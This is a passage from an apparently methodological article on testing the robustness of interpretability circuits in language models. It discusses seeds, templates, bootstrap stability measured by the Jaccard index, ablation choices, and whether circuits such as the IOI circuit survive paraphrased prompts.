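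The formula assumes that the researcher fixed the pass criterion beforehand and counted every seed except the one used to discover the finding, where it passes by construction. If a researcher finds a circuit in one of nine Pythia seeds and it passes in the other eight, the bound is 69%.

### Why the bounds do not apply to model families

Random seeds suit this calculation because anyone with enough money can train more models with the same recipe and new seeds, and the choice of seed number is unrelated to the finding. Neither is true of model families. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because research or commercial interests determine which models exist. He compares this to cognitive science, which has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

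Families are also related to each other. Their developers train on overlapping web text and copy each other's architectures. Some use distillation, training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, which may come from another company. A few developers also produce most of the models that interpretability researchers study.

If a finding passes in five families, putting n = 5 into the formula still gives 55%, but that percentage doesn't refer to any defined population of families. The five results are also not independent. Three of the families may share the mechanism because they were trained on much the same data, just as prompts from one template share a sentence frame. In principle this is another design effect, but nobody can estimate ρ without unrelated families to compare.

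Tests on other families are still useful, because one clear failure refutes a claim about all language models, however the researcher chose the family. Passes are more convincing when the families differ in ways that might affect the mechanism, so three families with different developers, training data and architectures are better evidence than six descendants of one model. The researcher should name the families that passed and not report a pass rate.

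Templates fall between seeds and families. A researcher can always write more templates, but those written by one person tend to share that person's habits. The design effect only measures variation among templates like those in the sample.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a study runs S seeds on T templates with m prompts for each combination. If templates and seeds don't interact, the variance of the average score is

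template variance/T + seed variance/S + prompt variance/(TSm)

Take invented values of 1.0 for templates, 0.5 for seeds and 1.5 for prompts, and a budget of 9,000 prompt runs:

| Seeds | Templates | Prompts per combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 600 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 100 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.24 |

Going from 10 templates to 100 helps a lot, but the next 900 add almost nothing, because by then most of the error comes from having only nine seeds. The first design is also misleading, because a researcher with one seed cannot estimate the variance between seeds and would report a standard error of 0.26, about a third of the true one.

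In practice, a new template costs more than another prompt from an old one. Within a single network, minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives the best number of prompts per template:

m = √( (cost of a template / cost of a prompt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If writing and checking a template takes as much effort as running 100 prompts, the best number of prompts per template is 10 at ρ = 0.5 and 30 at ρ = 0.1. Medical surveys involve the same trade-off. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a Vermont study in which laboratory data cost little once a clinic had joined, but interviews were expensive. The researchers therefore collected laboratory data from about 121 patients per clinic and interviewed only about 15.

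When a steered model samples its answers at random, researchers need to run each prompt more than once, but extra runs stop helping much even sooner. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the mean score by a third and averaging six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

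How many seeds to test depends on which property of the finding matters. In the Pythia models Trott studied, attention to the previous token rose along nearly the same curve in every seed of a given size, with an average correlation of 0.99. The layer where it appeared was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A few seeds might be enough to describe the timing, but a claim about the layer needs more.

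It makes sense to test templates first, in the original network, because these tests need few resources and a failure would change the claim before anyone tests it elsewhere. For a claim about a training recipe, the next step is at least five further seeds, or all of them if the developer has released only a few. Other model families come last, unless the claim is about language models in general. In that case, an early test on one very different family can make the remaining tests unnecessary.

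## Repeating the analysis on the same model

Before changing any templates, a researcher needs to know how much the result varies when nothing of substance changes. Suppose a search with new templates finds a circuit that shares half its connections with the original. If two searches with the original templates also find circuits that share only half their connections, the mismatch may reflect variation between searches rather than a failure to generalise. Comparisons across seeds, checkpoints and models need the same baseline.

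### From scores to circuits

Automated searches usually select edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them if the three inputs to each attention head count separately. Méloux and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search as a statistical estimate with three steps:

1. The researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version, such as the same sentence with unrelated names. They patch one edge at a time with its activation from the corrupted prompt, and record how much the output changes.
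2. They average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
3. They keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring sign, and drop the rest.

Because the last step applies a cut-off, a tiny difference in scores can change which edges are in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. Suppose the circuit has room for only one of two edges, whose true average scores are 0.102 and 0.100. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.005, so the weaker edge will score higher about 39% of the time if the errors are independent. When many edges have scores near the cut-off, many of them will enter or leave the circuit between repeated searches, even though no score changes much.

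Exact scoring is also slow because it takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's score on a prompt from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that activation. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted prompt and the original. These approximations add noise of their own, and with plain EAP the standard deviation of an edge's score often exceeded its mean.

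### The Jaccard index and its value by chance

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have 120 distinct edges in total, so their index is 80/120 = 0.67. At this size, an index of 0.8 requires at least 89 shared edges, because 89/111 = 0.80. In general, two circuits of k edges that share s of them have an index of s/(2k − s).

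Circuits of different sizes can't score 1, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. For example, a 50-edge circuit inside a 100-edge one scores 0.5. It is therefore best to fix the number of edges before comparing circuits.

If someone picks k edges at random, twice, from a model with E edges, the expected score is roughly

k / (2E − k)

*Explanation Multiplicity* uses this formula for GPT-2 small. The result is 0.003 for 200-edge circuits, which corresponds to about one shared edge, and 0.18 for 10,000-edge circuits.

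It is easy to score above chance on this measure, because most edges have little effect on any given task. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in 330 searches for a single task, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit. Two random sets of 100 edges would score about 0.0015 if drawn from the whole model, but 0.12 if drawn from those 464. A score of 0.1 can therefore be dozens of times the chance level even when the circuits agree very little.

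### The split-half ceiling

The split-half ceiling is the agreement between two analyses that differ only in which half of the data they used. To measure it, the researcher splits the prompts at random, runs the whole search on each half and calculates the Jaccard index of the two circuits. They repeat this with other random splits and take the average.

Suppose the original templates and a new set yield circuits that score 0.55 against each other. If the ceiling is 0.58, the new templates have made almost no difference beyond the usual noise, but if it is 0.95, they have changed the circuit a lot. The researcher should measure the ceiling separately for each set of templates, because one may be noisier than the other.

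Every template should appear in both halves, since otherwise the split also changes the wording, which can distort the ceiling. The searches being compared should also use as many prompts as each half contains, because agreement tends to rise with the amount of data. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated each search in vision transformers 20 times with batches of 8 to 128 images and found that circuits from larger batches overlapped more. If a researcher measures the ceiling on halves of 500 prompts but compares circuits found with 1,000, the ceiling will be too low and a real difference may look like noise.

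The same procedure works for other kinds of findings. For a probe or a steering vector, the researcher derives a direction from each half and measures the angle between the two directions.

### Results from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the noise by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts from the dataset with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets for each task and reran EAP-IG on each. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement (matching a verb to a singular or plural noun) and greater-than (completing a range of years with a later year). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

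The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 across the eight combinations of model and task with listed results. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at that value. The index varied widely between combinations. The table also gives the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
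|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |

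On IOI, the Llama circuits failed to match the full model on about two thirds of prompts. The search had not found a good circuit, so finding a different one each time is not surprising. The greater-than results are more worrying because those circuits matched the model on 79% of prompts and still overlapped very little.

When the researchers drew fresh datasets from the same kind of source instead of bootstrapping, the mean index was 0.790 rather than 0.561, and the error of the Llama-3.2-1B circuits on IOI fell from 0.66 to 0.15. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But fresh datasets contain sampling noise too, so if that were the explanation, circuits found on them should agree no better than circuits found on bootstrapped datasets. The two experiments probably differed in something else, such as the size or make-up of the datasets. The 0.561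 result is therefore a poor estimate of the noise in other studies, though it is a reason to measure that noise.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of the eight combinations in the table meets this standard. The threshold is much stricter for small circuits. If two six-edge circuits differ by one swapped edge, they share five of seven distinct edges and score 0.71. In one comparison of search settings, the IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model had 3 to 12 edges. The index also gives crucial and marginal edges equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

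Researchers can look for such a core by counting how often each edge appears across repeated searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran three searches for each condition in their copying experiments. The circuits had different edges but performed the same function, and the researchers recommend keeping only edges that most runs select. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead counts selections across a range of search settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* leaves out components whose inclusion is too uncertain, and reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between runs with different seeds on 100 image classes. The overlap is high largely because the method drops the components most likely to vary. Researchers still have to test whether a consensus circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

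### Reducing the noise with better scores

Some of the variation comes from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of it to how EAP-IG combines gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. This gives every step equal weight, even if the activation hardly changed during some of them. Their alternative is based on conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step and adds up the results.

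An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Two edges feed into an output that adds their effects, and the input moves in three equal steps.

| Edge | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG score | Conductance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 2/3 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 1 |

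Edge A changes most during the middle step, when the output doesn't respond to it. EAP-IG still credits A with that change and ranks it above B, although B has the larger effect. Conductance ranks the two correctly, and Wu and colleagues prove that it always does when the output is a sum of separate branches. A real network also mixes its branches in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't cover the whole model.

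They tested the method on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement, used each subset to find a circuit, and compared all six pairs of circuits. This procedure is close to measuring a split-half ceiling. They also kept the templates separate so that differences in wording could not add to the variation. The conductance circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits but were not consistently more faithful, so the benefit is mainly in repeatability.

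The result addresses only part of Méloux and colleagues' criticism. Better scoring removes approximation error, but an edge's true effect still varies from prompt to prompt, and the researcher has to choose the other settings.

### Changing the settings

Two researchers with the same model and prompts may choose different settings. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each result with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On greater-than, one version's circuit had an overlap score of 0.086 because it had 10 edges, the median circuit had 28, and they shared three. On IOI, one version scored 0.071, but the two circuits had only nine and six edges, and shared one. Such small circuits exaggerate the disagreement, and the two greater-than circuits could have scored at most 0.36 even if one had contained the other.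 The two greater-than circuits still had almost the same circuit error, 0.20 and 0.19, so their performance gave no reason to prefer either, which may be a case of non-identifiability.

*Explanation Multiplicity* examined the settings more systematically, though only for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its preregistered plan combined seven kinds of choice, including the search method, the ablation, the measure of success, and which prompts to sample. It then summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. 48% of the statements placed the behaviour in the early layers and 44% in the late ones.

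Circuit size accounted for much of this disagreement, since it ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even among circuits of equal size, compared only by layer, 27% of pairs still differed. Fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but only from 73% to 59%. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. This is consistent with the bootstrap results, because a statement about early or late layers is too coarse to change when a few edges do.

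The circuits also succeeded on different prompts. Any two were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would have agreed nearly as often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated a search with fixed settings. This suggests that different circuits from one repeated search may perform the same function, while circuits from different settings may not. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this needs a direct test.

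### What to put in place of a missing component

To test a component or edge, a researcher has to replace its activation with something else, a step called ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the main options:

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and may take the model far outside its normal range.
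- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation is ordinary activation patching, usually from a corrupted version of the prompt.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to the representation of the input, and uses the activations that result.

Zero ablation tests a different claim from mean or resample ablation. For example, a head's output might be 5.0 on every IOI prompt, plus or minus 0.2 depending on which name is repeated. Zero ablation removes the whole output, so the model may break down, which would make the head look essential. Mean ablation removes only the 0.2 variation that carries information about the names. If the claim is that the head helps to identify the indirect object, mean or resample ablation is the relevant test.

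The replacement value was one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identified. Others include whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to ablate at every token. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested its faithfulness by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

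Later studies have measured how much the choice of method affects the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared tests that keep only the selected edges with looser tests that keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. The looser tests raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size.

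With noise ablation, the researcher must also choose how much noise to add. Méloux and colleagues tried nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the overlap between circuits was most erratic around 0.2. The components that respond to slight noise may differ from those that respond to severe noise, so a description of a circuit should state the amplitude used to find it.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

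A circuit that is faithful on average can look terrible on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this is often an artefact of division. They define unfaithfulness as

| 1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect) |

where the effect is the change in the output measure between the corrupted prompt and the original. Here are three prompts with invented numbers:

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
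|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

The circuit comes closest to the model on prompt 3 but gets by far its worst score there, because the formula divides by 0.02. Averaging the three scores gives 3.42, which suggests that the circuit is useless. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 5.12/6.02 = 0.85, an unfaithfulness of 0.15.

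Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from GPT-2 small. One prompt scored as high as 20 while most others from its template scored well. Extreme scores usually occurred where the full model's effect was near zero, and the raw gap on such prompts tended to be small. They therefore recommend adding up the effects across prompts before dividing. But errors in opposite directions then cancel out. If the circuit overshoots by 0.4 on one prompt and undershoots by 0.4 on another, the summed score is perfect. Also reporting the average size of the raw gap would reveal these errors.

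### Running the search on a random network

A randomly initialised copy of the model is also a useful control for circuit searches. The researcher repeats the search on it with the same prompts, settings and circuit size. Several copies are better than one, because a single copy may be unusual.

The IOI measure needs adjusting here because an untrained network has no systematic preference for the right name. Its average logit difference is close to zero, so a faithfulness ratio would again divide by a tiny number. The researcher can instead report the raw gap or use He and colleagues' measure, the share of prompts on which patching switches the answer. The split-half ceiling is also worth calculating for the random networks. If their circuits agree between halves as well as the trained model's do, for example because edges near the output always score highest, stability is not evidence of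 a learned mechanism.

*Explanation Multiplicity* used another control, random sets of edges in the trained model. This control tests whether the search does better than random selection, but not whether it would also find a circuit in a network that has learned nothing. At equal circuit sizes, statements about layers differed in 27% of pairs for the real circuits and 38% for the random sets. With all sizes pooled and size included in the statement, the random sets looked more consistent than the real circuits, because large random sets touch every component and so all yield the same statement. Random controls therefore need to match the circuit's size.

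### A procedure

1. Run the original code twice on the same prompts. If the results differ, find out why before measuring anything else.
2. Write down the scoring method, ablation, corrupted prompts, output measure and number of edges.
3. Split the prompts in half at random, with every template in both halves, and search each half. Repeat with at least 20 splits. Report the mean Jaccard index, its spread and the value expected by chance.
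4. Bootstrap the prompts 100 times at full size, and record how often each edge appears.
5. Test the circuits on prompts that none of the searches used. Report the ratio of summed effects, the average raw gap, and whether different circuits succeed on the same prompts.
6. Change one setting at a time, starting with the ablation and the output measure, and then try a few combinations.
7. Repeat the search on several randomly initialised networks.

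| Sign of trouble | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is low, but rises with more prompts | Sampling noise | Collect more prompts, or use a less noisy scoring method |
| The ceiling stays low, but the circuits are faithful and succeed on the same prompts | Several sets of edges do the same job | Make a claim about roles or a shared core, and drop the list of edges |
| The ceiling is high, but the circuits are unfaithful | The search repeats the same mistake | Allow more edges or change the method |
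| One change of setting yields a very different circuit | The result depends on that setting | Name the setting in the claim, or withdraw the claim |
| A few prompts have enormous unfaithfulness scores | Division by a small effect | Check the raw gaps on those prompts |
| Random networks pass the same tests | The tests do not detect learned mechanisms | Choose a stricter criterion before going further |

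## Changing the wording: paraphrases and held-out templates

Once researchers know how much a circuit varies between searches on similar prompts, they can change the wording. The IOI circuit was found using a handful of sentence templates, most of which describe two people going somewhere and one giving the other something. A person would solve a reworded version the same way, but the model might use different components.

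### Rewording in steps

It helps to make small changes before large ones, because a researcher who changes everything at once can't tell which change broke the finding. The first two rows below use a prompt that asks a model to grade text. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) investigated this kind of task. The other two rows use IOI.

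| Step | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction | "Rate how similar these sentences are, from 1 to 5" | "On a scale of 1 to 5, how close in meaning are these sentences?" |
| Rename the field labels | "Sentence 1:" and "Sentence 2:" | "Text A:" and "Text B:" |
| Change what the sentence describes | "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" | "Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to" |
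| Change the sentence structure | "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" | "John, who was at the store with Mary, gave a drink to" |

In the last example the right answer is still "Mary", but neither name occurs twice, so the proposed IOI circuit has no repetition to detect. The researcher should decide before the test whether the claim covers such sentences. This one is a fair test of the claim that these 26 heads identify indirect objects, but it is irrelevant to the claim that GPT-2 small discards repeated names when there are any.

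The researcher next runs the full model on each new template. If the model does no better than guessing on a template, there is no successful mechanism to find there. The researcher can set a minimum, such as preferring the right name on 90% of prompts, and drop every template that falls below it. They should do this before looking at the circuit's results, drop whole templates rather than single prompts, and report how many they dropped. Otherwise they could blame the model whenever the circuit fails on a template.

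The corrupted prompts need checking too. In each template, the corrupted version should change the same piece of information as in the original. If the method patches activations position by position, the clean and corrupted versions should also have the same number of tokens. Feldhus and colleagues matched token lengths for this reason.

### Splitting the data by template

Suppose a researcher has 15 templates with 1,000 prompts each, and sets aside a random 20% of the prompts for testing. Every template will appear on both sides of the split, so the test shows only whether the circuit works with new names and objects. To test new wording, the researcher has to set aside whole templates and use them neither to find the circuit nor to choose its size or settings. (The split-half ceiling needs the opposite arrangement, with every template in both halves.)

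Templates that are nearly the same should all go in either the search set or the test set. The IOI templates come in two name orders, and a researcher who searches on one order and tests on the other has hardly changed the wording. Similarly, if a language model wrote ten paraphrases of one sentence, all ten should go in the same set as the original.

Templates with different numbers can have the same wording. Wu and colleagues list 15 numbered templates for subject–verb agreement, each with a singular and a plural version, but four pairs have identical sentence frames as printed, which leaves 11 distinct frames. Someone who split this dataset by template number could easily test on a frame they had also used in the search. For their coding tasks, the researchers guarded against a similar problem by treating two versions of a template with opposite answers as one template when they averaged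 the overlap between templates.

A researcher with 20 templates might divide them into five groups of four, search for a circuit using four of the groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. Each template is then scored with a circuit that was found without it. The report should include all 20 scores as well as the average, since a circuit that works on 18 templates and fails on two has a different scope from one that is mediocre on all of them.

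### Testing the old circuit and searching for a new one

A circuit can generalise to new wording in two senses, which need separate tests. The original circuit may still reproduce the model's behaviour, or a fresh search on the new wording may find the same circuit.

In a transfer test, the researcher freezes the circuit and measures its faithfulness on the held-out templates. They can compare the result with two baselines of the same size, a circuit found on the held-out templates and a random set of edges. The pass criterion needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a circuit that performs the task much better than the model is also a poor description of the model.

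In a fresh search, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on the new templates with the same settings and number of edges, then compares the overlap between the new and original circuits with the split-half ceiling. This comparison can mislead if the reworded prompts reuse the original names and nouns, because the two searches then share much of their sampling noise, while searches on two halves of a dataset do not. As a result, the overlap can match or exceed the ceiling even though the wording has changed the circuit.

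To avoid this, the researcher can split the names and nouns into halves A and B. They compare the circuit from the original wording on half A first with the circuit from the original wording on half B, and then with the circuit from the new wording on half B. Both comparisons involve different content and equal amounts of data, so if the circuits consistently match less closely in the second, the difference comes from the wording.

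| Old circuit on the new wording | Overlap with the fresh circuit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Near the ceiling | One mechanism covers both wordings |
| Faithful | Low | The model has redundant routes, so the claim should not depend on a list of edges |
| Unfaithful | Near the ceiling | A few missing edges matter a lot, or the test itself breaks on the new wording |
| Unfaithful | Low | The model uses something different, and the claim covers only the original wording |

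### The IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it

The third row describes what happened to the IOI circuit. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested it on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve. The algorithm discards the repeated name and outputs the other, so they repeated both names. Their DoubleIO prompts add a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the sentence in which John gives something away. TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so that her name occurs three times and John's twice.

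They generated 200 prompts in each format and measured the logit difference for the full model and for the original circuit alone.

| Format | Full model | Circuit | Circuit's score as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse on the new prompts, though it still scored Mary higher on average. A logit difference of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1. The circuit's score hardly fell, and on TripleIO it was more than two and a half times the full model's. A researcher who required only that the circuit keep at least 80% of the model's score would have reported that it generalises perfectly.

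Nainani and colleagues traced the result to the way researchers isolate a circuit for testing, which is to mean-ablate every path outside it. In ordinary IOI prompts, only John's name is repeated, so the original circuit contains a path from John's second mention to the heads that detect repetition. It has no such path for Mary, because those prompts never mention her twice. On a DoubleIO prompt, the ablation therefore removes the evidence that Mary's name is also repeated. The detecting heads respond only to John, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers' attention away from him, and the circuit outputs the correct answer, "Mary", because of the ablation.

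The researchers call this S2 Hacking, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject. It shows up clearly in head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads. In the full model, this head splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

They then searched for a new circuit on each new format. Both new circuits contained every head of the original, with 92% of edges overlapping for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They differed from the original by having extra edges from the added words. The heads generalised to these prompts, but the complete list of connections did not. The transfer test alone would not have shown either result.

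The results are also evidence against the rival algorithm, which counts mentions and outputs the name mentioned less often. On TripleIO it would output "John", but the model leaned towards "Mary". Another rule, avoiding the most recently mentioned name, fits the results on all three formats. John is the last person mentioned before the gap in every prompt, so distinguishing this rule from the others would require templates in which he is not.

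### Groups of templates that share almost no edges

Nainani and colleagues added sentences to one basic frame. Later researchers compared a wider range of frames, with less reassuring results. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found that circuits depend on the template, and proposed looking for one circuit per template instead of one per task. Wu and colleagues, who report this finding, cite the paper's example of a model solving IOI with different algorithms for different templates. Franco and colleagues used a different search method, so the two studies together make it less likely that one faulty method produced the effect.

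Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task, from various templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2, then compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard index. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also report that circuits depend on the template in IOI and in Pythia-160M. Their IOI circuits for GPT-2 small are weaker evidence, because the average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the network.

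One possible reason for the split, which Wu and colleagues do not propose, is that some of the subject–verb agreement templates require more work from the network than others. In four of the 11 distinct frames, the verb has to agree with the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parents", so the information about number is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the other seven, the relevant noun is further back, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", and attention heads have to carry the information forward. It would be easy to check whether the split follows the position of the noun.

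Low overlap doesn't prove that the circuits do different things, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' results for Pythia showed. The circuits for the two sentences just quoted had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. Wu and colleagues tested whether these circuits did different things by running each prompt through the other's circuit. They measured the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

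| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the …" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The exchange worked fairly well in one direction and failed in the other. The researchers interpret the negative score as the borrowed circuit pushing the model towards the wrong verb, but the circuit may have done nothing. When a circuit contains no useful edges, this test returns the model's score on the corrupted prompt, which is normally negative because that prompt favours the other verb form. The published table leaves out that score, so readers can't tell which happened. Either way, the failure matters to anyone who hopes to control a model through a circuit they found on other sentences. But this is one pair, which the researchers picked as an illustration. Testing each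 template's circuit on every other template would show how common such failures are.

### Two studies in which circuits survived paraphrasing

Méloux and colleagues also reran their circuit searches on paraphrased prompts. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.799, compared with 0.561 when the researchers resampled the original prompts, so paraphrasing appeared to change the circuits less than resampling did.

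These two averages cover different sets of experiments. The researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, and that task had unusually stable circuits under resampling, which raises the bootstrap average. On the five combinations of model and task that went through all the tests, the means are:

| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset (bootstrap) | 0.43 |
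| Fresh datasets from the same kind of source | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

The like-for-like gap is even wider. Paraphrasing also did slightly better than fresh datasets, which are a better baseline here than the bootstrap because the bootstrap circuits were also much less faithful. This result would make sense if the paraphrases kept the original names and years, because the searches would then share their sampling noise. The researchers don't explain how they wrote the paraphrases, so a reader can't check this or judge how much the wording changed. The safest conclusion is that some kind of paraphrase, probably a mild one, left most of the edges in place.

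Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as showing that paraphrased prompts can yield "dramatically different circuits". The version they cite, an October 2025 preprint, reports the opposite. It already contains the 0.799 figure and states that paraphrasing gave more stable and more faithful circuits than the bootstrap. Its abstract may have caused the confusion, since it lists paraphrasing among several perturbations and then reports high variance overall. The mistake doesn't affect Wu and colleagues' own experiments, but their paper should not be counted as confirming an earlier result.

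Feldhus and colleagues studied much larger models as judges. They gave five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families five grading tasks, such as rating the grammar of a sentence or the similarity of two sentences. For each task, they built 100 to 500 pairs of prompts in which the two prompts deserve different ratings, and looked for the edges that account for the difference in the model's expected rating. Restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of this difference in 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, while restoring random edges recovered almost none of it.

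When they reworded the instructions and searched again, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the field labels noticeably reduced the overlap, possibly because the model uses the labels to locate the texts it has to compare. The split-half comparison may overstate how robust the circuits are to rewording, because the reworded prompts presumably contain the same graded texts as the originals.

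Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect. The researchers gave the models the same items but asked for a category, such as yes or no, instead of a rating from 1 to 5. Of the 17 heads they analysed from Gemma-3-12B's two circuits for judging grammar, three were in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. The model's verdicts can also change. It rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

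### How much the designs explain

| Study | Model and task | Change in wording | Source of each circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | GPT-2 small, IOI | Extra sentences that repeat the right name | A dataset in one format | 92% and 85% of edges |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | Different sentence structures | A single prompt | Almost none between two groups |
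| Méloux and colleagues | GPT-2 small and two Llama models, IOI and greater-than | Unspecified paraphrases | Average over a dataset | 0.80 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Five larger models, grading tasks | Reworded instructions | A dataset of prompt pairs | About equal to the split-half figure |

The studies that found high overlap combined scores over many prompts, and at least two of them changed the wording without changing the core of the problem. The study that found almost no overlap identified a separate circuit for each prompt and compared different grammatical constructions. Both differences widen the gap between the results.

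Averaging can hide differences between templates completely. Take two templates, three edges with invented scores, and room for two edges in the circuit:

| Edge | Score in template A | Score in template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Template A's circuit has edges 1 and 3, and template B's has edges 2 and 3, so their Jaccard index is 1/3. A search on an equal mixture of both templates selects edges 1 and 2. If a researcher lightly paraphrases every prompt and the scores stay the same, a second search selects the same two edges, so the Jaccard index between the two searches is 1. The averaged circuit is stable under this paraphrasing, but it matches neither template's circuit and omits edge 3, the only edge they share.

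Single prompts have the opposite problem, because nothing averages out the noise in their scores. But noise can't be the main reason for the two groups, since it would also have reduced the overlap within them.

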